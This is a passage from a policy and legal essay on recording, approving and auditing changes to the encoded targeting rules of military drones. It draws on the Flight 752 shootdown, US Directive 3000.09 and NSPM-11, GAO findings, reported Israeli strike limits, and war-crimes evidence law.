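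A separate Canadian team used classified intelligence and the launcher's technical specifications. Its report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021), concludes that the available information is consistent with a misalignment, which it puts at 105 degrees. It also concludes that the operator probably failed to align the launcher or to correct the error in the six hours it was deployed. The team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without permission. But it concluded that his mistakes were not the whole explanation, because commanders had put the launcher on high alert beside an international airport and left the airspace open.

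The team doubted other details. According to *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report, Iran claimed that the misalignment dated from a 100-metre move at 04:54 Tehran time and that the unit was then on standby until 06:07, five minutes before the airliner departed. Iran did not specify what the crew switched off, but if standby meant switching off the radar, the crew would have had little chance to notice the error.

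Outsiders can therefore be sure that an Iranian missile hit an airliner, which Iran admits. The misalignment is still a likely explanation, but only Iran can prove it. Canada's government also accused Iran of bulldozing the crash site before investigators arrived.

Attestation alone would not have exposed a misaligned launcher, because its files could have been correct. An engagement record would also need the heading the launcher was using, the time of the last alignment and the result of an independent check. Such a check was possible that night because the airliner was broadcasting its position, and a computer that compared the broadcast with the radar track would have found them more than 100 degrees apart. Checking drone B against a landmark with a known position might have revealed the 110-metre error before the drone fired.

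A foreign investigator would still have to trust the country that held the launcher's data. Iran could have reduced the need for that trust by giving Ukraine or Canada a hash of the data on the first day. A court or an agreed group of experts could then have checked any data Iran released later against that hash.

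## What armed forces require and what they do

An investigator can use an attestation or an engagement record only if someone made the weapon produce one. Whether anyone does depends largely on what armed forces require in their own policies, and much of the American policy is public.

The Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original in 2012, annotates the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), in June 2026. An instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software", which governs how the department writes and manages software, took effect on 8 September. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) quotes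 the instruction's rules on AI.

| Does it require... | Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 | Accelerated Mission Software, as Harper reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version history? | No, but technologies must be "auditable by" relevant personnel | No | In part: "a record of models, versions, and significant datasets" used to make or test software |
| Named approval? | Three senior officials, for new or substantially changed autonomous weapons | "Federal Government knowledge and approval" for a company's material changes | A human, for AI-made changes to safety-critical functions |
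| A change record its readers can understand? | No, but controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators" | No | None reported |
| Notice to particular people? | No | Only to the government, of a company's changes | None reported |
| Retention for a set time? | No | No | None reported |
| Proof of the version in use? | No, but operators must get "transparent feedback on system status" | No | None reported |

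Nothing quoted in the table would require a headquarters to keep a record like the one for version 42. General cybersecurity rules fill part of the gap. Directive 3000.09 requires protection under Instruction 8500.01, which relies on a federal catalogue of security controls. One of those controls requires an organisation to review each proposed configuration change, document its decision and keep the record for a period it chooses.

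A drone unit that applied this control to its rule file would have a history of versions and approvals. But its reviewers would have to consider only how a change affects security and privacy, not how it affects people living near a clinic. The organisation also chooses which types of change the control covers, so it could include the rule file and leave out the site list.

### What Directive 3000.09 would make of version 42

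The directive added the word "auditable" in 2023. Scharre connects it with deep learning, the technique behind most modern recognition models, whose results are often hard to explain. The directive's glossary doesn't define the word, so a manufacturer could claim to satisfy it with either a signed log of every edit or design documents written before the first flight. The requirement is stricter for more dangerous systems, because the directive calls for measures "appropriate" to the possible consequences of an unintended attack or outside interference. One could therefore argue that an armed drone needs the signed log, but the directive doesn't say so explicitly.

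Another passage, which bears more directly on silent edits, requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the commander thinks the limit is 500 metres and the file contains 300, the drone's limit no longer matches the commander's intentions. The directive therefore doesn't allow the mismatch that a silent edit creates, but it also doesn't require a record that would reveal the edit.

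The strictest procedure is the senior review. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and one other under secretary must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. One 2023 addition, which Scharre calls "particularly consequential", requires a new review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones and take it outside the earlier approval. A protective distance isn't on that list. It could be considered part of the algorithm, or a number that can change while the algorithm stays the same. The officials could settle this in advance by writing the permitted range of distances into their approval, as weapons reviewers could.

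The patrol drone may not need a senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that finds targets and presents them to an operator still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator decides which to engage. A human must confirm each of the drone's targets, so it would probably qualify. Changing "human confirmation" from "required" to "not required" would make it an autonomous weapon, which does need the review. The directive provides no technical means of stopping this one-line edit or alerting the three officials to it. A release program that blocked the file until they signed it would stop the edit and alert them.

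Officials must document any decision that a weapon is exempt, and should do so before formal development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't call for them to review the decision when someone edits a setting in the field.

Its rules on testing come closest to the change-impact analysis described earlier. After the initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system" must go through appropriate testing to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features, and the testers must identify any new operating states. Testers would catch the deleted clinic if they treated the site list as part of the system, but not if they regarded it as ordinary map data. A commander is also unlikely to send version 42 to Pentagon testers while rockets are landing on the town, so such tests suit new software and models better than a change of limits during an operation.

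The directive also requires the senior officials to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, because a fault such as mistaking ambulances for trucks needs a prompt fix. But a bad edit can be made just as quickly, and the directive doesn't also require a record of the changes.

In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 text listed three officials who could request a waiver, joined by "and". The 2023 text replaced "and" with "or", and Scharre notes that this in theory lets any one of them ask alone. Scharre also notes that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended and now has to "provide sufficient confidence", which is a weaker requirement. Both edits are tiny in a text diff. Scharre linked to a side-by-side comparison of the two versions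 and explained the important changes in plain English. Lawyers and commanders need the same kind of comparison and explanation when a rule file changes, preferably before the new version takes effect.

### The update ordered in June 2026

NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. By early December the department did not appear to have published a new text. The department would also have to notify Congress of any change.

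The memorandum comes close to banning silent edits, but only by outsiders. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, trace this requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

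The clause would stop the patrol drone's manufacturer from sending out a new recognition model overnight without telling anyone. It wouldn't cover a headquarters that changed its own rule file without telling its lawyers. The memorandum also doesn't define a material modification, although it defines eleven other terms. A supplier might not count a retrained model as one, even if it accepts images that the old model rejected. "Federal Government" approval is also vague, since a contracting officer in Washington could give it without anyone telling the drone's commander.

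The memorandum is much more exact about reporting exceptions. If an agency keeps a contract with a company that has repeatedly acted against the policy, the agency's head must report the exception in writing to two named presidential advisers within 30 days, and can't delegate the task. An armed force could word a duty to report loosened engagement limits in the same way.

The passage on accountability makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for meeting certain obligations at every level of command. These obligations cover censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and Americans' civil liberties and privacy, but not the law of armed conflict, which binds commanders anyway. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who oversaw policy on emerging weapons, reads the passage more broadly, as a commitment to a human chain of command that both parties have long supported.

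More detail may exist in documents that aren't public. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex and a policy on AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements", both within 90 days. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, including ways to verify that a system still conforms to its specification. These methods could include attestation, but the memorandum doesn't require it.

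Other governments' texts also put more weight on responsible people than on records of edits. Britain's JSP 936, whose first part the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, relies on senior officers in each defence organisation to oversee responsible AI. An investigator could know who those officers are without knowing who approved a particular limit. Governments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed eleven guiding principles in 2019. These call for accountability within "a responsible chain of human command and control" and for risk assessment throughout a weapon's development and deployment. None mentions a history of changes. The talks have since turned to drafting elements of a possible international instrument.

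### Code written with AI

The software instruction contains the most specific requirement for records. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August 2026. Teams that use AI to generate or test their software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The record goes into an evidence package, similar to the list of components that suppliers already provide with software.

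If an AI agent drafted version 42 for the patrol drone, this record would show which model wrote it. That is part of what Kainan and Hershman proposed for AI-written commits, but the rules Harper quotes don't mention the instructions and documents the agent received.

A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. A limit on attacks near hospitals should count as such a function, if the team treats a rule file as software. SLSA's strictest level requires two trusted people. The developer who gave the agent its task might also approve the result, and Harper's account includes no rule against this. Developers "remain fully accountable" for what the AI produces, which gives them a reason to read it carefully, but they may know nothing about the law of targeting.

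These safeguards apply to AI-written changes. An officer who changes 500 to 300 by hand would need to follow only whatever rules govern ordinary edits. That distinction makes little sense for a weapon's limits, since a human's mistake endangers the clinic just as much.

The instruction also prohibits staff from entering non-public code or configuration scripts into AI services that the department hasn't approved. A legal adviser therefore couldn't paste the drone's rule file into a public chatbot and ask what had changed. If the department wants its lawyers to have AI-written explanations, it will have to provide an approved tool.

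### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined how the Pentagon carries out its "Responsible AI" policy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance data or help with tactical decisions.

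Four officials said their project's requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The tenets are six priorities that the deputy secretary set out in 2021, including monitoring systems in use. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The other seven expected monitoring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

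Ten projects are too few to represent the department, as GAO cautions, and some were at an early stage. An official whose project is years from deployment may reasonably not know who will monitor it. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in his January 2026 strategy, told the department to move faster. Still, every component had taken at least one step to put governance in place for its project, and nine had set up or begun setting up oversight bodies.

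The survey answers don't show whether any of the ten teams could produce a history of changes to its system. A team that monitors a recognition model's results might notice that an update has made the model accept more trucks, but it would still need the change record to find out which update was responsible.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a binding instruction. Directive 3000.09, however, requires the use of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles, one of which is that AI should be "traceable", and with its related 2022 plan for Responsible AI. In April 2026, the department's own records listed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work as unfinished.

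The directive also makes the under secretary for research and engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for turning the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". The latter's office contains the division for Responsible AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the division had filled three of its ten posts by February. Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the department was restructuring it. A council meant to discuss such issues across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Few people therefore have the job of deciding what a drone must record to count as "auditable", the term the directive uses.

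The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

### What suppliers' software records

Suppliers of combat software already produce a great deal of data. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), by the researcher Gerald Mako, describes products for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that are to fly alongside crewed jets. In April 2026 the Air Force asked for nearly $1 billion to buy the first of these drones. The paper describes what the products offer but does not independently test them.

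Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew one of these aircraft, the YFQ-42A, for four hours in February. The software carried out high-level commands from a person on the ground, who could still intervene. Mako lists three kinds of record from such work: simulation logs, results from tests with real components, and live flight data. Some suppliers also build in monitors that keep the software within tested limits and return control to a person when necessary.

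These records help weapons reviewers judge whether an aircraft behaves predictably. They don't show who changed a limit or who approved it, and Mako describes no signed or append-only record of configuration changes. Mako warns that frequent updates sent by radio make it harder to keep audit records current, and that secrecy limits how closely the government can examine suppliers' algorithms. A hash can prove which version of a program was running without revealing the code, but reviewers can't compare what two versions do if they can't run or read either of them.

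The aircraft's open design creates a further need for records. The Air Force has adopted a common architecture that lets different companies' software fly the same aircraft. During a three-hour flight in April, Northrop Grumman's test aircraft, Talon IQ, switched between programs from Applied Intuition and Accelint, then returned to Northrop's own. An engagement record for an armed aircraft of this kind would have to show which program was in control when it attacked, and that every program applied the rules in the same way. If one company's software measured 300 metres from the wall of a clinic and another's measured from its centre, switching programs would change what the aircraft could attack without any edit to the rule file.

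### Speed against procedure

In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, quoted by NPR, Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles "measured in months and years". He said military AI would be a race, and that moving too slowly carried more risk for the United States than "imperfect alignment". A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force likewise said it would not tolerate slow bureaucracy while the threat was moving fast (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). NSPM-11 also attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

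Critics doubt that the safeguards will hold under pressure to move quickly. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights, though its objection concerns civil liberties more than targeting. Horowitz finds more continuity than change in the policy itself and thinks the problem is its implementation. Rules about accountability work only if the people who enforce them respect institutional checks, he argues, and many people don't trust this White House to do so. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, rejects the idea that one must choose between speed and safeguards, but adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. The Pentagon's own 2022 plan similarly presented Responsible AI as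 a way to speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust.

Hegseth's complaint is strongest against procedures that take months, such as buying a weapon or taking it through senior review. The counter-drone memo that Vincent covered in November is also mainly about buying and fielding. Recording a change is much faster. In the trials of gittuf, checking an update took well under a second, and computing a hash takes less. The delay comes from waiting for a lawyer to read the change or for an ally to acknowledge it, and a force can shorten those waits by preparing versions in advance. Even a commander who skipped every review could still keep the log.

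The log is also more useful when rules change more often. A unit can probably remember what it changed if it edits its rules twice a year, but not if it edits them twice a day. With such frequent edits, its soldiers are also more likely to be working from an old version.

In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page timetable dated 30 November and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The planners were to send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to build unmanned systems rapidly and "operationalize adaptation", which means changing them often. Requiring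 a common change record now, while the command is choosing its systems, would be far easier than adding one later to thousands of drones from a dozen suppliers.

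## Using the records to hold people to account

If the patrol drone kills a family near a school, lawyers will want to know whether the state investigated properly, who authorised the limit the drone was using, and whether a commander knew, or should have known, what that limit would allow. A change record can supply part of each answer.

### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 oblige states to search for people suspected of the gravest violations and to try them or hand them over. Additional Protocol I also requires commanders to prevent, stop and report violations by their forces. None of these treaties describes how to run an investigation. The fullest guidance is the non-binding *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*, which the Geneva Academy and the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2019. The guidelines separate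 criminal investigations into suspected war crimes from administrative ones, which can deal with other violations and with faults in training or orders. They also recommend that armed forces routinely record their operations.

Administrative inquiries matter for encoded rules because a bad rule can lead to deaths without anyone committing a crime. If the drone attacks a listed truck 400 metres from the school, the attack complies with version 42. Investigators could still ask why a change made because of launchers near one clinic also applied near the school.

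The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), which advises armed forces on civilian harm, says the first check of an allegation should decide only whether it is credible, not whether anyone broke the law. CIVIC (2023) also says that forces using remote strikes must be able to investigate them, which may mean reviewing the footage and the decisions behind a strike. For a weapon with encoded rules, those decisions include any edits to the rules.

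Boulanin and Bo (2023) go further in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, arguing that states can't meet their duty to punish war crimes unless they can trace what an autonomous weapon did back to the people who developed and used it. They recommend that states write down who is responsible for what, and when each person's responsibility starts and ends. If states ban some autonomous weapons, Boulanin and Bo want the ban to cover designs that make tracing impossible, possibly including machine-learning models that nobody can explain. That might rule out the patrol drone's recognition model. A change record can identify who installed the model, but not why it mistook an ambulance for a truck.

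### Who authorised the rule, and who knew

Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do. A victim's government can therefore hold the state responsible for an unlawful attack without knowing which officer approved version 42 of the rules, but a criminal court needs to know because it tries individuals.

The Protocol holds superiors responsible for a subordinate's violation if they knew about it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers military commanders who "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of their forces' crimes. In the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC judges read "should have known" as a duty to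 find out. Under the Statute, civilian superiors, such as ministers, are responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that information counts against a superior if it reached him, even if he never read it. A delivery record could therefore show that a commander had the information in the change report for version 42, even if he never opened it. If headquarters never sent the report, a commander who should have asked for it might still be liable under the Rome Statute.

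What the commander did next also matters. The ICC convicted Bemba in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, largely because they disagreed with the trial judges about whether he had taken all reasonable measures. For the drone, the log would show whether the commander restored the 500-metre limit an hour after the first report of dead civilians or three weeks later.

Whether command responsibility covers a machine's mistakes is less clear, because both treaties refer to violations by people. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako first writes that the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies. He later presents it as a key remedy, under which a commander is liable for deploying a system with serious and foreseeable defects. The second position requires a court to treat the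 weapon much like a subordinate.

Prosecutors could instead charge the person who ordered the rule. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The change report for version 42 stated that about 6,200 people lived in the newly opened areas, so an approver could hardly claim to have thought the areas were empty. Carelessness is harder to prosecute. Boulanin and Bo note that lawyers still disagree about whether recklessness or a failure to act is enough for a war crime, and they ask whether failing to suspend an autonomous attack could count.

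| Question | What the records can show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What was the rule? | Its text, its effect and the version the drone had loaded | Whether the rule was lawful |
| Who approved it? | Which keys signed, and when | Who was holding each key, and whether a superior applied pressure |
| What did the commander know? | Which reports arrived, and how the commander answered the test question | What the commander believed, or had heard in conversation |
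| Why did the rule change? | The written reason | Whether that was the real reason |
| Was the decision reasonable? | The options on file, such as a lawyer's request to limit the change to one clinic | How a competent commander would have weighed them |

### Turning a log into evidence

A court needs some proof that a record is what the person presenting it claims it is. American federal courts used to hear a witness on this point even when nobody seriously disputed it. Since December 2017, two additions to Federal Rule of Evidence 902 have allowed a qualified person to certify digital records in writing instead. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by a system that produces accurate results, and it would suit the drone's engagement record. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and in practice the certifier usually confirms that the copy and the original have the same hash.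 The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. American courts-martial have their own rules of evidence, modelled on the federal ones. The ICC has no fixed list of requirements for authenticating records, and its judges decide how much weight each item deserves.

A matching hash shows only that the copy equals what the examiner found. If someone altered the drone's memory on Monday and the examiner copied it on Tuesday, the hashes will still match. To cover the time before the copy, investigators need a chain of custody, which lists everyone who held the evidence and when. Soldiers are already receiving legal and practical guidance of this kind. A guide from the Ukrainian legal group ULAG (2026) includes a sample custody form and guidelines on battlefield evidence. For the drone, the form should start with the soldier who removed the memory unit. If the drone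 transmitted a hash of its engagement record before anyone touched it, investigators can also check the contents against that hash.

Authentic records can still contain false statements. American courts restrict hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof that it is true. A distance that the drone calculated automatically generally isn't hearsay, because no person stated it. But a lawyer who wanted to use the sentence "Rocket launchers are firing on the town" in the change record to prove that the launchers existed would need a witness or an exception to the hearsay rule, such as the one for public records. The lawyer could use the sentence without either to prove only what the commander had been told.

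### How long to keep the records

In the United States, the Federal Records Act forbids agencies from destroying records except under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, so an agency must keep any record that no schedule covers. The Act sets no single retention period for rules of engagement or records of strikes. The period depends on which schedule applies. The combatant commands use a schedule in a Joint Staff manual.

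Records of encoded rules could be destroyed too early if they are classified as computer settings. The National Archives' general schedule for technology records allows agencies to destroy records of configuration changes five years after a new version replaces the system, or once they no longer need the system. A records officer might apply that schedule to version 42, although the same change issued as a written order would count as an operational record. The ICC has no time limit for prosecuting war crimes, so a court could need the file long after the schedule allows its destruction. A force should therefore classify the file as an order from the start.

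Cost is a poor reason to delete the important parts of the records. At two kilobytes each, a million engagement records take up two gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Adding ten seconds of video to each would take another ten terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard disks. Video of entire flights takes far more space, because a six-hour flight at the same quality produces about 22 gigabytes. A force could delete those recordings after a year unless somebody had reported harm.

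Record-keeping rules don't guarantee that anyone keeps the records. In 2012 ProPublica and The Seattle Times found that many US Army units had lost or destroyed their field records from Iraq and Afghanistan. Some units were told to erase their hard drives before going home, partly because of confusion about who should keep classified files. A drone unit could lose its records the same way if the only copy were on a laptop at the base.

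### Who can order records kept or handed over

The commander who opens an investigation can order the unit to preserve its files, but may also be the person who approved the rule. The Pentagon's inspector general is outside the unit and can demand its records, although the Secretary of Defense can block some inquiries on national security grounds and must then explain the decision to Congress. Congressional committees can also subpoena records. An automatic hold would be faster than any of these. After a credible report of civilian harm, the software would be unable to delete any records about the drone involved until someone outside the chain of command lifted the hold.

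Judges can order disclosure too, but they often defer to claims of secrecy. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia during a test of secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued for the accident report. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report, which no judge had read. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment. In criminal cases, a 1980 law lets American judges review classified evidence privately and approve a summary for the defence. A readable change report would make such a summary easier to write, since a judge could remove the map and leave the new limit.

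The ICC can ask a member state for records, and the state can object on national security grounds. The United States and Israel aren't members and don't have to comply with such requests.

### Israel's limits on civilian harm

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army changed the number of civilians an officer could put at risk to kill one militant. People applied this limit; it was not a setting in an autonomous weapon. But a small edit to the number could still have large effects, and the public learned of the change mainly from insiders.

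The first detailed account came six months later, in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call. Six intelligence officers described using an AI program, Lavender, to mark suspected militants. One source recalled a fixed limit of 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another recalled 15. An officer, B., said the number "went up and down", from 15 in the first week to five and then up again. For comparison, an American general said in 2021 that he had needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike that put 15 civilians at risk during the campaign against Islamic State.

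Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises a December 2024 New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation found that an order issued immediately after the attack let mid-ranking officers strike targets where up to 20 civilians risked being killed. The army also removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day. From November 2023 it tightened the rules, halving the number of civilians who could be put at risk in a strike on a low-level target. The Jerusalem Post cites an anonymous senior officer from the same investigation, who said the leadership had believed Israel faced an existential threat.

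The IDF told the Times that its rules had changed but that its methods were lawful. According to The Forward, the IDF also pointed out that Hamas places itself among civilians. In an earlier written reply to the Guardian, the IDF had insisted that its procedures require it to assess each target individually and that it doesn't approve strikes by category. It also said that its legal practice "did not change during the course of the war". That statement is about who counts as a lawful target, so it doesn't contradict the later admission that the rules of engagement had changed.

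The accounts also differ about the rules before the war. The Jerusalem Post reports a limit of five civilians, or rarely ten. Tal Mimran, a former army legal adviser quoted by the NZ Herald, said the limit in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. The sources for +972 Magazine said the army had previously allowed no civilian deaths in assassinations of low-ranking militants. These figures may all be right for different ranks or years.

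| Disputed point | Accounts | Could a preserved change history settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a junior militant | 15 or 20 | Yes; both could be right on different dates |
| First reduction | After a week (+972 Magazine's source B.), or from November (Reuters on the Times) | Yes |
| Legal approval | A source says the army's international law department gave "sweeping approval" | It could show who signed and for what, but not whether the advice was sound |
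| Weighing of each strike | The army says officers did this; the six officers describe fixed numbers | No; that requires records of the strikes |
| Motive | The army cites military need; some officers speak of revenge | No |

Other settings reportedly changed too. Lavender rated people from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative. According to +972 Magazine, the army had approved Lavender's lists after checking several hundred names and finding 90 per cent of them correct. Lowering the threshold admits weaker matches, so the 90 per cent figure would no longer hold. A dated history of the threshold would let investigators tell which strikes were made under the tested setting.

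The army denies that Lavender works this way and calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence. But the army doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

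Knowing when the rules changed would also help measure their effects. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The limit rose on the day the war began, so comparing deaths before and after can't separate the effect of the new rule from that of the war. The later drop to five and the rise that followed would allow a better test if people outside the army knew when they happened.

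A perfect change history couldn't show whether a limit of 20 was lawful. The law requires a commander to compare each attack's expected harm with its expected advantage. A limit can be compatible with this requirement if officers still refuse strikes that are within the limit but excessive. It becomes unlawful in practice when officers treat it as an allowance and stop making the comparison.

Three years into the war, insiders were still disclosing figures. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* (2026) quotes a veteran who objected that the army couldn't authorise risking 300 civilian lives and still claim to have done everything to avoid harm. The Israeli news site NEWSru reported in August 2026 that every targeted killing in Gaza now needs the personal approval of the Chief of Staff, Eyal Zamir. If so, anyone investigating a later strike would know whose approval to look for.

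### Blame for the person who signed

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way an operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A signed log could make this worse. B. told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A log would contain his approvals and perhaps nothing about the officers who shouted for more targets. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

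The remedy is to record the conditions of each approval along with the signature. For the patrol drone, that means recording the higher order it fell under, how long the approver had, how many other requests were waiting and what the screen displayed. If an operator had 20 seconds because headquarters demanded 200 approvals a day, the inquiry should include the person who set the quota. Prosecutors may still pursue the junior officer because that case is easier to prove, which a log cannot prevent.

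### Decisions moved out of the record

Officials who expect someone to read their records may put less in them. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed imminent strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a private messaging app, with some messages set to disappear. The public found out because one official had added a journalist by mistake. A federal judge then ordered the agencies involved to preserve the remaining messages.

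Changes to encoded rules are harder to keep off the record than spoken orders. A general can loosen a limit for soldiers by telephone, but somebody has to change a drone's file to loosen its limits, and the drone can reject any file without the required signatures. The reasons for a change are easier to leave out. An officer might enter "operational need" in the record and explain the real purpose in conversation. If the record cites an oral order as authorisation, the person who received the order should write down who gave it and when. Even a false note would at least commit its writer to an account that others can contradict.

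### Commanders who hesitate

Some officers fear that a permanent record will make them slow or timid, because a lawyer will have a month to judge a decision they made in a minute. This concern has some merit, since delay can also get people killed.

But courts judge commanders on what they knew at the time, and a record made then is the best protection against hindsight. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for destroying homes across northern Norway. He had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges acquitted him on that charge because of how the situation had appeared to him, though they convicted him on others. If the reported launchers near the clinic turn out to be farm lorries, the commander will want proof of the intelligence available that morning.

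Armed forces can also separate learning from punishment. After a serious aircraft accident, the US military runs a safety investigation, in which it can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate legal investigation. A drone unit could likewise promise confidentiality in safety interviews, but the promise shouldn't cover the change log, because both sets of investigators need the facts in it.

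### What an enemy could learn

An enemy who learned that the limit was 300 metres could park launchers 290 metres from the clinic. This is a good reason to keep current rules secret, but not a reason to avoid recording them. The drone has to carry the limit anyway, and an enemy may work it out from captured machines or by watching which launchers survive. A central history would reveal more, such as how quickly headquarters loosens its rules under pressure, so it needs better protection than any single drone's file.

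Courts could delay publication until a rule has expired. Publishing it can still be dangerous after that, because a force may use the same 300-metre limit in its next war. In that case, a judge might disclose that the limit fell by 40 per cent and who approved it, but withhold the distances.

### Investigators who answer to the people they investigate

The 2019 guidelines call for independent and impartial investigations, but the investigators usually belong to the same armed force. In August 2026, i24NEWS's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* (2026) reported that the Israeli army's fact-finding body had reviewed about 150 exceptional incidents since the war began. Two weeks later, a critical article in +972 Magazine, *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended* (2026), reported that only two soldiers had been convicted of harming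 Palestinians since 7 October. A review can properly end without a trial, so these figures don't show how many cases deserved one. In the United States, the Pentagon has not released its findings on the Minab school strike.

Good records make some kinds of cover-up riskier, because an outside witness may hold a hash that exposes a replaced file years later, when a different government is in office. They don't make an investigator independent, however. CIVIC also recommends working with civilian organisations, which can supply photographs and testimony that the army lacks. A hospital's list of the dead, for example, could prompt investigators to request the drone's records for that hour.

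The Rome Statute gives armed forces a further reason to look at these records. The ICC generally can't take a case that a state is genuinely investigating. If military investigators had access to the full history of version 42 and never opened it, prosecutors could use that to argue that the investigation wasn't genuine.
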